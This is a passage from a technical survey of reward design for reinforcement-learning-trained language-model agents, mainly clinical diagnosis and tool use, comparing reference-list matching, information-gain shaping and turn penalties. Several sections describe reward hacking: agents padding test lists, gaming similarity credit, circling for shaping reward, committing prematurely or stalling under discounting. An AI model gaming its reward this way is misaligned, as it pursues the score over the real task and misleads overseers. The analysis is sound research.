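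Qian and colleagues tested how much this partial credit helps by making the match coarser in steps until only a perfect set of calls earned any reward. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, the three-level match beat the all-or-nothing match by 46.2% to 36.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 53.0% to 51.4% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, and 44.1% to 36.0% with a Llama model of similar size. It's not obvious why. The smaller Qwen model made ordinary calls about equally well under both rewards, but it declined irrelevant tools 56% of the time with partial credit and 12% without it. The Llama model made large gains on ordinary calls but none on declining irrelevant tools.

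The formula does not penalize extra calls to a tool that appears in the reference. If the agent calls the imaging tool for the chest, the pelvis and the abdomen when the reference lists only the abdomen, it still gets a perfect score, because the set of tool names is right, the abdomen call matches and the sum ignores the other two calls. *MedExAgent* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses count-aware Jaccard for the tool names, which lowers the total in this case from 5 to 4.33 out of 5. The penalty is mild because the tool-name term is worth only one point, however many parameters there are. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) goes further and gives 30% of its process score to a check on the number of calls. The original formula is still in use, for example in *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026).

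This may also not count as multi-turn training, because Qian and colleagues cut each multi-step example into single steps and put the earlier dialogue in the prompt. The agent always continues from a history that matches the reference, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. After training, accuracy on the benchmark's multi-turn tasks was 18.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and below 4% for the three smaller ones. Small models may be bad at these tasks anyway, but the training gave them no practice at continuing from their own earlier steps.

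### What a match takes for granted

A reference list records what a doctor did, and using it as a reward assumes that this was what the patient needed. Hsu and colleagues, who take their lists from case reports, say that the lists can include redundant tests and tests ordered for treatment. For example, an agent would earn credit for ordering a blood-type test before an appendix operation, though the test can't help to find the diagnosis. An ultrasound is a sensible way to look for appendicitis, but ordering one would count against the agent if this patient's doctor had gone straight to CT.

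The simulator can make this worse. In Hsu and colleagues' environment, a test missing from the report comes back as unavailable, so the agent loses a turn but learns nothing false. In MedExAgent, an offered test that isn't on the record comes back with "No significant findings", so an agent that ordered the ultrasound would be told, in effect, that the inflamed appendix looked normal.

A model can agree more closely with the reference list and still diagnose fewer cases correctly. On Hsu and colleagues' harder benchmark of 300 rare-disease cases, MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.52 and diagnosed 63% of cases correctly, while GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.49 and diagnosed 82% correctly. Part of that gap must come from GPT-5.4 interpreting the results better, which no measure of overlap can detect.

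Scoring against a single list also assumes that there is a single good path. Two doctors with the same blood results may reasonably order different tests next, one screening broadly and the other trying to confirm a suspicion. Hsu and colleagues tested a related problem, using supervised training instead of a reward. They reconstructed the documented path for each case, in which every test returns a result and there are no false leads, and trained a model to imitate it. The model did no better than the untrained one given a structured prompt. It had learned the format but got stuck whenever a case left the ideal path. It helped to add work-ups that other language models had produced by interacting with the simulated case, and to branch several continuations from the same point. The equivalent for a reward would be to score the agent against the closest of several acceptable lists for each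 patient, although someone would have to write those lists.

None of the five measures depends on the order of the tests, either. If the CT scan has already shown a swollen appendix, a urine test adds little, yet it still raises the score because it is on the list. The reward gives the agent a reason to finish the list after it knows the answer. OpenAI's o3-mini and the 8-billion-parameter model that Hsu and colleagues trained had almost the same F1 over the whole benchmark, at 0.50 and 0.51. A clinician who did not know which model was which rated their work-ups of 100 of the rare-disease cases, and found the sequence of tests good in 36 of o3-mini's work-ups and 49 of the trained model's. The clinician also judged 35.8% of o3-mini's tests redundant, compared with 18.4% of the trained model's. This was one clinician, but differences of that size should worry anyone who relies on F1. Scoring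 step by step, as ToolRL does, is too strict about order, since it counts the right test one turn early as a mismatch.

Finally, a match earns credit whether or not the agent used the result. An agent that settled on appendicitis in the first turn and then ordered the four listed tests without using their results would score the same as one that needed them to reach the diagnosis.

### The case for lists anyway

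Matching an agent's actions against a reference list takes little compute, because a program can do it without a judge model and sometimes without running the tools. *SpaceTools* (2025), which trains models to reason about space using tools, includes a baseline that compares each call with a recorded one and never executes it. The recorded calls still have to be supplied, and in this case they came from Claude.

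Reference lists also give the algorithm a learning signal when every rollout for a patient ends in a wrong diagnosis. A rollout that ordered the CT scan then scores higher than those that ordered nothing useful, and GRPO's normalisation gives this difference its full effect even if the match has a small weight. So on the hardest cases, where the agent never gets the diagnosis, it learns only to imitate the list. That seems acceptable early in training but less so later.

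An agent earns a match only by ordering a test that is on the list. Hsu and colleagues tried giving partial credit for tests that resembled the listed ones, measured by the similarity of their names' embeddings (numerical representations). The agent learned to order tests with similar names but different diagnostic purposes, and its reward rose without better diagnosis. Strict matching prevents this, though an agent can still get more matches by ordering extra tests.

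Skills an agent learns by matching a reference list can carry over to tasks without one. Qian and colleagues gave their trained models a web search tool and questions scored only on the final answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 52.0% to 60.0%, and its searches fell from 1.77 to 1.32 per question. The objections above therefore justify using a list carefully more than they justify abandoning it.

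### Withholding credit when the diagnosis gets worse

In a second version of their paper, Hsu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, with a reward that still uses the list but credits a match only under stricter conditions. Their agent can order at most one test per turn, for up to eight turns, and must state its current best diagnosis each turn. Readers of the transcript can therefore check whether and how the diagnosis changed after each result.

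The check uses PrimeKG, a graph of medical knowledge in which links connect related diseases. If $b_t$ is the diagnosis the agent states at turn $t$, $s^*$ is the true one, and $h$ is the number of links on the shortest path between two diseases, then the progress after the test at turn $t$ is

$$\delta_t = h(b_t, s^*) - h(b_{t+1}, s^*).$$

A test keeps its credit only if $\delta_t \geq 0$, meaning that the leading diagnosis did not move further from the truth. With $A$ for all the tests ordered, $\tilde A$ for those that pass the check and $M$ for the reference list, the reward is a modified Jaccard overlap:

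$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{|\tilde A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}.$$

The agent that ordered a blood count, a CT scan and a chest X-ray had a Jaccard score of 2/5. If it had switched its diagnosis from gastroenteritis to kidney stones after the blood count, and if kidney stones were further from appendicitis on the graph, the score would fall to 1/5, because the blood count would be removed from the numerator but stay in the denominator.

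If the reward required actual progress, $\delta_t > 0$, an agent that reached the right diagnosis early could earn nothing for confirming it. It would also have an incentive to keep changing its diagnosis so that it could show progress.

The full reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis, plus $R_{\text{test}}$ capped at 0.4, plus 0.1 for correct formatting, minus a small penalty for ordering the same test again under another name. Because of the cap, a wrong diagnosis with a perfect test list always scores below a correct diagnosis with no matches.

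Hsu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 32,681 example turns, then trained it with GRPO on 2,896 simulated cases, with 8 rollouts per case. Before any of this training, the model diagnosed 46% of cases correctly on the standard benchmark, MedR-Bench, and 45% on the rare diseases. Afterwards, accuracy depended on the test reward as follows:

| Test reward | MedR-Bench | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
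| None, diagnosis only | 69% | 64% |
| Jaccard overlap | 75% | 73% |
| Jaccard with the check on the diagnosis | 77% | 73% |

The largest gain comes from adding a reference list, which is the best evidence for plain matching despite its flaws. The check adds 2 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. Results for the final model had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points over three runs, so the versions with and without the check can't be distinguished on accuracy.

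They differ in the steps leading to the diagnosis. By the end of training with plain Jaccard, 15.2% of tests were followed by a move away from the true diagnosis, compared with 4.6% with the check. Hsu and colleagues conclude that, with the check, the agent reaches its diagnosis with far fewer orders that set it back.

That's true, but the share of tests followed by a move towards the truth hardly changed, at 34.7% with Jaccard and 35.1% with the check. By subtraction, the share followed by no movement rose from about 50% to about 60%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in harmful moves. The agent may have become better at not being misled by results, or it may have learned to change its stated diagnosis less often, since an agent that repeats the same diagnosis every turn always passes the check. We can't tell which from the published figures. No movement isn't always bad, because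 a result that confirms the right diagnosis also leaves it unchanged.

The check also conflates ordering a test with reading it, so an agent that orders the right scan but misreads it loses credit for the scan. The scheme still depends on the list, too. A sensible test that the case report doesn't mention earns nothing, uses one of the eight turns, and slightly lowers the score by enlarging the denominator. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their check reduces this dependence without removing it, and that case reports tend to leave out routine tests.

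### Doing without a list

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, do not use a reference list. Their 7-billion-parameter agent works on pathology cases, naming up to ten candidate diagnoses and proposing further tests. A 32-billion-parameter model judges whether those tests could distinguish the candidates, and the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 if they could. This addresses the objection about a single good path, because any set of tests that separates the candidates can earn the bonus. Hua and colleagues note that different pathologists may suspect different diseases in the same case.

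Whether the bonus works is unknown, because they never compared accuracy with and without it. They do report that it lengthens training, which took about 40 hours with the judge of tests and about 28 without. The bonus also depends only on the agent's own candidate diagnoses, so it rewards separating ten wrong diagnoses from one another as readily as finding the right one.

The bonus also brings padding back, because more tests make it easier to separate the candidates and nothing in the bonus discourages a long list. In one published example, a man with a history of liver cancer had a mass under his tongue, and the biopsy showed liver-like cells and plugs of bile. The trained agent ranked liver cancer first, then asked for 14 antibody stains, two other stains and five gene tests.

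## Relevance as information gained

A question or test can also earn credit for how far its result narrows the range of possible diseases. An ultrasound counts as much as a CT scan if it settles the diagnosis equally well, whether or not the patient's doctor ordered one. Instead of a reference list, the designer needs the probability of each disease before and after every result. A simulator can calculate these probabilities exactly, but a patient's record doesn't contain them.

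### How much an answer reduces uncertainty

The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If disease $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

It is 0 when one disease is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the patient with abdominal pain has a 50% chance of appendicitis and a 25% chance each of gastroenteritis and a kidney stone. The agent orders a blood count. For illustration, say that white cells are high in 80% of patients with appendicitis and in 40% of patients with either of the other diseases. Bayes' rule then gives:

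| | Appendicitis | Gastroenteritis | Kidney stone | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| White cells high | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| White cells normal | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.08 |

Information gain is the drop in entropy. A high count lowers entropy by 0.17 nats. A normal count raises it by 0.04, because it weakens the leading diagnosis without replacing it with another. The chance of a high count is 60%, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.17 − 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.09. A single answer can leave the agent less certain, but the expected gain is never negative. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) uses the same drop as a reward and identifies its expected value as the mutual information between the answer and what the agent is trying to find out.

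### A bonus for ending certain

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, add information gain to the training reward:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - c\,n + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} (H_{t-1} - H_t).$$

$U$ is the utility of the final action, taken from a table like the earlier one for admitting a patient or sending them home. The agent asks $n$ questions, with a penalty of $c$ for each, and $\lambda$ is the weight on information. The entropies come from the simulator's exact probabilities, so the agent can't earn credit just by sounding sure.

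Written out, the sum is $(H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \cdots + (H_{n-1} - H_n)$. Every entropy between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel:

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} (H_{t-1} - H_t) = \lambda\,(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}).$$

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Suppose the agent also orders a CT scan, and the two results together make appendicitis 96% likely and the other diseases 2% each. If the results are independent once the disease is known, the order of the tests changes the gain from each but not the total:

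| | Gain from blood count | Gain from scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count first | 0.172 | 0.672 | 0.844 |
| Scan first | 0.129 | 0.715 | 0.844 |

Murphy and Saenz train with GRPO and give each complete dialogue one score. $H_{\text{start}}$ is the same for every rollout in a group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. This leaves only $-\lambda H_{\text{end}}$, which rewards the agent for being certain at the end of the dialogue.

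Murphy and Saenz intend the credit to help the model identify which questions contributed to the decision, but in this form it can't do so within a rollout. If the agent orders the scan and then a urine test that changes no probabilities, the update treats both orders alike. The scan can still become more common, because rollouts that include it tend to end with lower entropy than rollouts that don't. But an ordinary outcome reward reinforces useful steps in the same indirect way. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives the same cancellation for chains of reasoning and uses it to avoid scoring intermediate states, since only the final state's bonus survives.

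The bonus, like a reward for matching a reference list, ignores what the agent does with its evidence. An agent could order both tests, find that appendicitis is 96% likely, send the patient home and still receive $0.844\lambda$. If gastroenteritis and a kidney stone called for the same action, telling them apart would also earn credit without helping the patient. Murphy and Saenz recognise this second problem and suggest instead rewarding a question according to how likely its answer is to change the best action.

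### When extra rewards leave the best policy alone

Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called shaping, and it caused problems long before language-model agents existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on shaping, that it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. It earned a reward during the half of each lap that took it towards the goal.

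In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If each step towards the goal also earns 3 points, a step forward nets 2 and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth therefore earns 1 point per round trip, and enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards each move from $s$ to $s'$ with

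$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Later rewards count for less than earlier ones when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, and equally when it is 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the cyclist loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in, so a lap earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so unless the designer knows more about the task.

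The guarantee has a condition that matters for interactions that end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. The intermediate potentials cancel, as the entropies did, and the total reward becomes

$$R_{\text{shaped}} = R_{\text{original}} + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on the state it ends in. In Grześ's example, one final state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering them from a state with zero potential gives shaped rewards of $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the worse state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. *Agentic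 In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the same condition for potentials that depend on the whole history of an interaction, as they must for an agent whose state is a transcript.

The information credit is potential-based in form, with $\Phi = -\lambda H$ and $\gamma = 1$, but the final potential $-\lambda H_{\text{end}}$ stays in the total. The best policy under the training reward can therefore ask more questions than the best policy under the original one, and Murphy and Saenz don't claim that the two policies are the same.

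Restoring the guarantee would remove the effect of shaping here. To cancel the final potential, the designer would add a reward of $\lambda H_{\text{end}}$ when the agent answers. The shaping rewards in every rollout would then add up to $\lambda H_{\text{start}}$, and GRPO would subtract that constant with the group mean. With one score per rollout, potential-based shaping either has no effect or changes the objective. It can speed up learning without changing the objective only if the algorithm gives each turn its own credit.

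Changing the objective can be a reasonable choice. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long computer tasks, deliberately keeps a final bonus for the state of the agent's workspace. The bonus is at most $\lambda$, and a run that passes always earns $1 + \lambda$, so no failing run can outscore it. Murphy and Saenz's bonus is also limited, because the hidden state in their diagnostic task has three levels and its entropy can't exceed $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the bonus is at most 0.22, which would still offset the penalty for seven questions at 0.03 each.

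An older reward from medical diagnosis lacks the bicycle fix. In 2022, Fansi Tchango and colleagues rewarded their agent for any change in its disease probabilities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new probabilities. The divergence is never negative, so an agent that swings from appendicitis to kidney stones and back is rewarded twice. This does less damage than it could because the reward's weight fades as the interaction goes on and the agent can't repeat a question. The agent also gets a second reward, inspired by potential-based shaping, for moving towards the correct list of diseases. This reward's weight grows over time.

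### Premature commitment in a simulated clinic

Murphy and Saenz tested the information credit on three tasks that are simple enough to solve exactly:

| Task | Findings to ask about | Final actions | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication refills | 12 | 5 | Severity: none, moderate or high |
| Diagnostics (acute chest or abdominal pain) | 18 | 5 | Severity: none, moderate or high |
| Dosing of a blood thinner | 6 | 3 | Nine combinations of clotting and bleeding risk |

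Each finding is either present or absent, and each question carries a penalty of 0.03. Murphy and Saenz calculated the best possible policy for each task. This policy accounts for how each possible answer would change the best action, and it stops when no question is worth the penalty. They call a rollout "oracle-grade" if its reward is within 0.03 of this policy's.

They then trained the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on 300 generated cases per task, with 8 rollouts per case. The main tests used 60 new cases and scored agents without the information credit, so an agent could not score well just by collecting its training bonus. Before training, they checked that asking questions was worthwhile and that the model sometimes produced oracle-grade rollouts. In diagnostics, the best policy beat the best fixed action by 0.161.

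The two main training methods in diagnostics were outcome-only, with $\lambda = 0$, and information credit, with $\lambda = 0.2$. Their figures are averages over three training runs:

| Diagnostics | Overall value | High-risk value | Moderate cases with an oracle-grade rollout | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
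| Information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

The best policy asks about 3.9 questions, and outcome-only training moved the agent further from that number even though it raised the average reward. In one abdominal pain emergency, the best policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and scores 0.83. The outcome-only agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient, scoring 0.17. Giving a final answer like this, before gathering the evidence needed to support it, is called premature commitment.

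The reward favours this shortcut. Murphy and Saenz built the task so that emergency treatment needs several supporting findings, while an intermediate action does adequately on common cases. If the agent chooses that action in all eight rollouts for a common case, the rewards differ only by the penalty for asking questions, and the shortest rollout gets the highest reward. Normalisation can turn even a difference of 0.03 into a full-sized update.

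The information credit raised overall value by only 0.028 over outcome-only training, and the runs' ranges overlap. The moderate cases are better evidence because there were 35 of them and the improvement was large. But a case counts if even one of twelve sampled rollouts is oracle-grade, so the figure measures what the agent can do more than what it usually does.

Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, far too few to establish an effect. One of the three outcome-only runs lost the single high-risk case for which the untrained model could produce an oracle-grade rollout, and none of the information-credit runs did. But the agents trained with information credit asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions on average on the two high-risk cases, so they were still committing early.

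### Choosing the weight on information

Under the original reward, a question is worth asking if it raises the expected utility of the final action by more than $c$. With the information credit, the condition becomes

$$\Delta U + \lambda\,\Delta H > c,$$

where $\Delta U$ is the expected rise in utility and $\Delta H$ the expected drop in entropy. Once $\lambda\,\Delta H \geq c$, the credit covers the whole cost of the question, even if the answer can't change the action.

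Murphy and Saenz use this threshold as a rule of thumb for setting $\lambda$. In the dosing task, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats, so $\lambda$ should be about 0.03/0.33, or 0.09. They trained one agent at each of four weights, including 0.1:

| $\lambda$ | Credit for 0.33 nats | Questions | Interactions with one question | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
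| 0.03 | 0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

The best policy asks about 2.8 questions, so the rule's weight was right for the number of questions, but it did not improve the decisions. Overall value at $\lambda = 0.1$ was lower than both the value with no information credit and the untrained model's −0.022. The untrained model had also asked 2.76 questions, so training at this weight mostly returned the agent to its starting number.

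Murphy and Saenz point out that the best policy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075, which leaves little to gain from asking. This explains why an improvement would be small, but not why the value fell. At $\lambda = 0.1$, 62% of interactions had only one question. If the agent always asked at least one, the other 38% must have averaged (2.67 − 0.62)/0.38, or about 5.4 questions, in a task with six findings. The same calculation gives 5.4 at $\lambda = 0$ and 5.5 at $\lambda = 0.2$. Changing the weight seems to have changed how often the agent held a long interview, but the agent does not seem to have learned when to stop. Its average number of questions resembled the best policy's only because some interviews were too short and others too long.

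The low-information agents did well on patients at high risk of clots, scoring 0.627 with no information credit and 0.825 at $\lambda = 0.03$, compared with 0.556 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Murphy and Saenz still classify the outcome-only agent's behaviour as an exploit, because its transcripts showed aggressive treatment on little evidence. Aggressive treatment suits patients who are likely to clot, but the agent hasn't found out which patients those are.

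A weight that works in one task may fail in another. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the agent asked too little in diagnostics and too much in dosing. One likely reason is that a task with nine hidden states can have up to $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, of uncertainty, twice as much as one with three, so the agent can earn more credit by asking questions.

### Training questions and answers separately

In a single reward, the credit for asking competes with the penalty for asking. Murphy and Saenz therefore also tried splitting each diagnostic interaction into two phases. In the first, the agent can only ask questions, and its reward depends on how well its findings reveal the hidden state. In the second, it can only choose an action based on those findings, and its reward is the utility of that action. One model performs both phases, but each phase has its own update, so good questions don't lose credit because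 of a bad decision afterwards.

After 40 training steps, this agent had the best high-risk value of any in the diagnostics experiment, at 0.248, and an overall value of 0.329. It asked 4.4 questions on average, and many of the extra ones went to patients who didn't need them. The share of benign cases with at least one oracle-grade rollout was 4%, down from 48%. Murphy and Saenz also chose this checkpoint by its results on the test cases, which inflates those results. By step 60, high-risk value had fallen back to 0.158, about the same as with information credit alone, and the agent was asking 5.0 questions. This was a single run with the same two high-risk cases, so the increase in questions is more credible than the gain in high-risk value.

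### After a supervised warm-up

A supervised warm-up can already teach careful questioning. For medication refills, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on 800 example interactions and then compared the two rewards:

| Medication refills | Overall value | High-risk value | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After the warm-up | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Warm-up, then outcome-only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
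| Warm-up, then information credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The warm-up made the agent more careful with high-risk patients but lowered its overall value, largely because the agent over-investigated harmless cases. Reinforcement learning raised overall value by cutting questions, but high-risk value fell below the untrained model's. The information credit only delayed this drop. At an early checkpoint, high-risk value was 0.205 with the credit and −0.007 without it, but by the end the two were nearly equal. There were only seven high-risk cases and one run per method.

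A warm-up can also leave out the most important examples. In diagnostics, Murphy and Saenz removed all the high-risk examples from the training set, and the resulting model never chose emergency treatment in any sampled rollout, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reinforce. When they kept 30% of those examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of rollouts, and at least one of twelve rollouts was oracle-grade for each of 14 high-risk test cases. Its average high-risk value was still −0.285, although its overall value was a respectable 0.337.

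The right behaviour exists and only needs to become common, which looks like a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Training with the information credit raised high-risk value to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases with an oracle-grade rollout fell from 100% to 14%, and the agent asked only 1.4 questions on those cases. It had learned to avoid the worst outcomes without learning the proper work-up. Training questions and answers separately raised high-risk value to 0.040 and reduced the same share to 36%, while the agent asked more questions everywhere. Adding the missing examples to the warm-up would be a more direct fix, and Murphy and Saenz recommend trying it before relying on reinforcement learning.

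### Information gain without known probabilities

A search agent has no table of probabilities for its possible answers, so several recent methods instead use the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer, which the designer knows during training. This rewards the agent for becoming more certain of the correct answer, whereas entropy rewards certainty about any answer. In the three-disease example, a high white-cell count reduces entropy by 0.17 whatever the patient has. The logarithm of the true disease's probability rises by 0.29 if the patient has appendicitis and falls by 0.41 if the patient has a kidney stone. The two measures have the same expected value, but only the second penalizes a misleading result.

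*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn for the change in the model's own probability of the correct answer. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), the last turn receives the outcome reward instead. These changes would also telescope if added into one score, but the algorithm keeps a separate reward for each turn. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) avoids telescoping by sampling several questions from the same point in a conversation and comparing their gains.

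Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, compare the documents that a search returned with random ones:

$$\text{IG}_t = \log \pi(a^* \mid \text{retrieved documents}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi(a^* \mid \text{random documents}_j).$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, $\pi$ is the model's probability, computed by averaging log-probabilities over the answer's tokens, and $N$ is 3. In one example, the task is to name the father of the father of experimental psychology. The log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" is −1.82 with the retrieved documents and −3.54 with random ones, so the search receives a credit of 1.72. This credit applies only to the words of the search query.

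With a 3-billion-parameter model, the information reward raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 40.3% to 43.0%. When unhelpful searches carried a full penalty, however, the agent learned to avoid searching and accuracy fell to 39.1%. Liang and colleagues therefore reduce negative scores to a tenth of their value. They also ignore scores between −0.5 and 0.5, because a good search can score below zero if the model already knows the answer. For example, a search for the Eiffel Tower's completion date scored −0.24 because the documents mentioned other years besides 1889.

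Another difficulty is that when the model in training is used to measure its own progress, the measure changes as the model does. For this reason, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which trains agents to ask users clarifying questions, scores the answers with a frozen model. The information reward in *InfoPO* credits replies that change what the agent does next, without using the correct answer. Like Fansi Tchango and colleagues' exploration reward, it measures the size of a change, not whether the change was an improvement.

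Even credit based on the correct answer can go to failed attempts. In *CIGPO* (2026), which applies information gain to agents that read evidence over several turns, rollouts with correct answers accumulated an average gain of 4.06, while those with wrong answers in a valid format accumulated 2.10. Some of the credit for failed rollouts is deserved, since an agent can find good evidence and misread it, but a large enough weight on information gain would reward finding evidence more than using it.

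For medical questioning, *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures information as facts learned about the patient. It splits each exam-style case into separate facts and hides some of them. After each reply, the agent summarises what it knows, and a language model checks which facts the summary contains. A question earns credit for each new fact, weighted by importance.

The weights come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For each fact, it averages how much that fact adds across every order in which the agent might learn the facts. In the earlier table, averaging over the two orders gives 0.15 for the blood count and 0.69 for the scan. Ding and colleagues apply the method to the log-probability of the correct answer. They argue that removing one fact at a time would undervalue overlapping evidence, because once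 a high white-cell count and tenderness on the lower right side are known, one more sign of appendicitis may barely change the prediction.

A softmax then converts the values to positive weights that add up to 1. This shrinks the differences, so values of 0.15 and 0.69 become weights of 0.37 and 0.63. Because every weight is positive, even a fact that makes the correct answer less likely earns some credit. The method also goes back to using a list, now of facts instead of tests, though the agent can uncover those facts with any questions.

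On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% with the information reward and 54.4% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The same models differed more on CMB, a Chinese exam they had not trained on, scoring 45.5% with the reward and 40.8% without it. The untrained model scored 44.5% there, so the reward mainly prevented training from lowering the score. The gap was wider for models trained on CMB itself, which scored 59.3% with the information reward and 51.4% with standard GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. That comparison changes both the reward and how the algorithm divides it among questions, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the information measure.

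## Charging for turns, tests and time

An agent that gathers evidence also has to know when to stop. It should order another test only if the expected improvement in its final decision exceeds the cost of the test. Let $V(b)$ be the expected score of the best available answer when the disease probabilities are $b$, and let $b_o$ be the probabilities after result $o$. A test with cost $c$ is worth ordering when

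$$\sum_o P(o)\,V(b_o) - V(b) > c.$$

Suppose the patient with abdominal pain has a 70% chance of appendicitis and a 30% chance of gastroenteritis, and a correct answer scores 1. Answering now is worth 0.70. For illustration, say that a CT scan shows an inflamed appendix in 95% of patients with appendicitis and 5% of patients with gastroenteritis:

| Scan result | Probability | Best answer | Chance it is right |
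|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed appendix | 0.68 | Appendicitis | 0.98 |
| Normal appendix | 0.32 | Gastroenteritis | 0.89 |

With the scan, the agent is right 95% of the time, so the scan raises the expected score by 0.25. It is worth ordering at a penalty of 0.10 but not at 0.30. If the scan shows an inflamed appendix, no further test can add more than about 0.02 to the expected score, so with a penalty of 0.03 per test the agent should answer.

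The calculation covers only the next test, so it can undervalue a test that is useful mainly for choosing the one after it. A full version would compare answering now with the best continuation.

*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) builds the same trade-off into its objective for diagnosis from text and images. The agent receives a penalty for each item of evidence it requests before it commits to a diagnosis. The largest penalty is $\lambda$, and the others are proportionally smaller. The agent's final score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct disease in its list, so moving that disease from fifth place to second adds 0.3, and moving it from second to first adds 0.5. Methods for other tool-using agents make similar comparisons. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one that chooses between answering, searching, checking and stopping by weighing each step's estimated gain against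 its penalty.

### Seven ways to charge

Most training rewards use something cruder than the stopping rule. The table compares seven length terms on two cases. The easy case takes three turns, including a blood test and a scan, and the hard case takes nine, including six blood tests and two scans. The wasted turn is an unneeded blood test. A correct answer scores 1, and the numbers are illustrative.

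| Length term | Easy case | Easy case with a wasted turn | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 8 turns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Flat bonus of 0.2 for finishing within 6 turns | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Fixed cost of 0.05 per turn | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft penalty of 0.05 for each turn after the sixth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Discounting by 0.95 per turn | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Cost per test (blood test 0.01, scan 0.20) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
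| Budget of 8 turns, told to the agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | Depends on the best guess at turn 8 |

A hard cap on turns stops endless loops, but it doesn't prevent wasted turns below the limit, and it cuts off any case that needs more. Telling the agent the limit at least lets it give its best answer before its turns run out.

DiagAgent's reward includes a flat bonus of 0.2, which the agent loses if it takes a seventh turn. No other turn affects the bonus, so the agent has no incentive to solve an easy case in three turns instead of six. On a hard case, it has a strong incentive to answer at turn six, but none to hurry after that.

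A fixed penalty per turn discourages wasted turns on easy cases, but it lowers the reward most on hard cases, which need more turns. A soft penalty lowers it less on hard cases because it begins only after a set number of turns. ResidencyRL's length penalty, for example, starts at 30 turns. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, sets the threshold separately for each task, at the number of calls in a reference solution plus some slack. This allows more calls on hard tasks, but only if they already have a reference solution.

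Discounting multiplies the final score by 0.95 for every turn, so a delay takes more off the score when the agent expects to do well. Discounting also shrinks penalties. If sending home a patient with an emergency scores −10, doing it after nine turns scores only −6.3, so an agent that expects to be wrong can improve its score by stalling.

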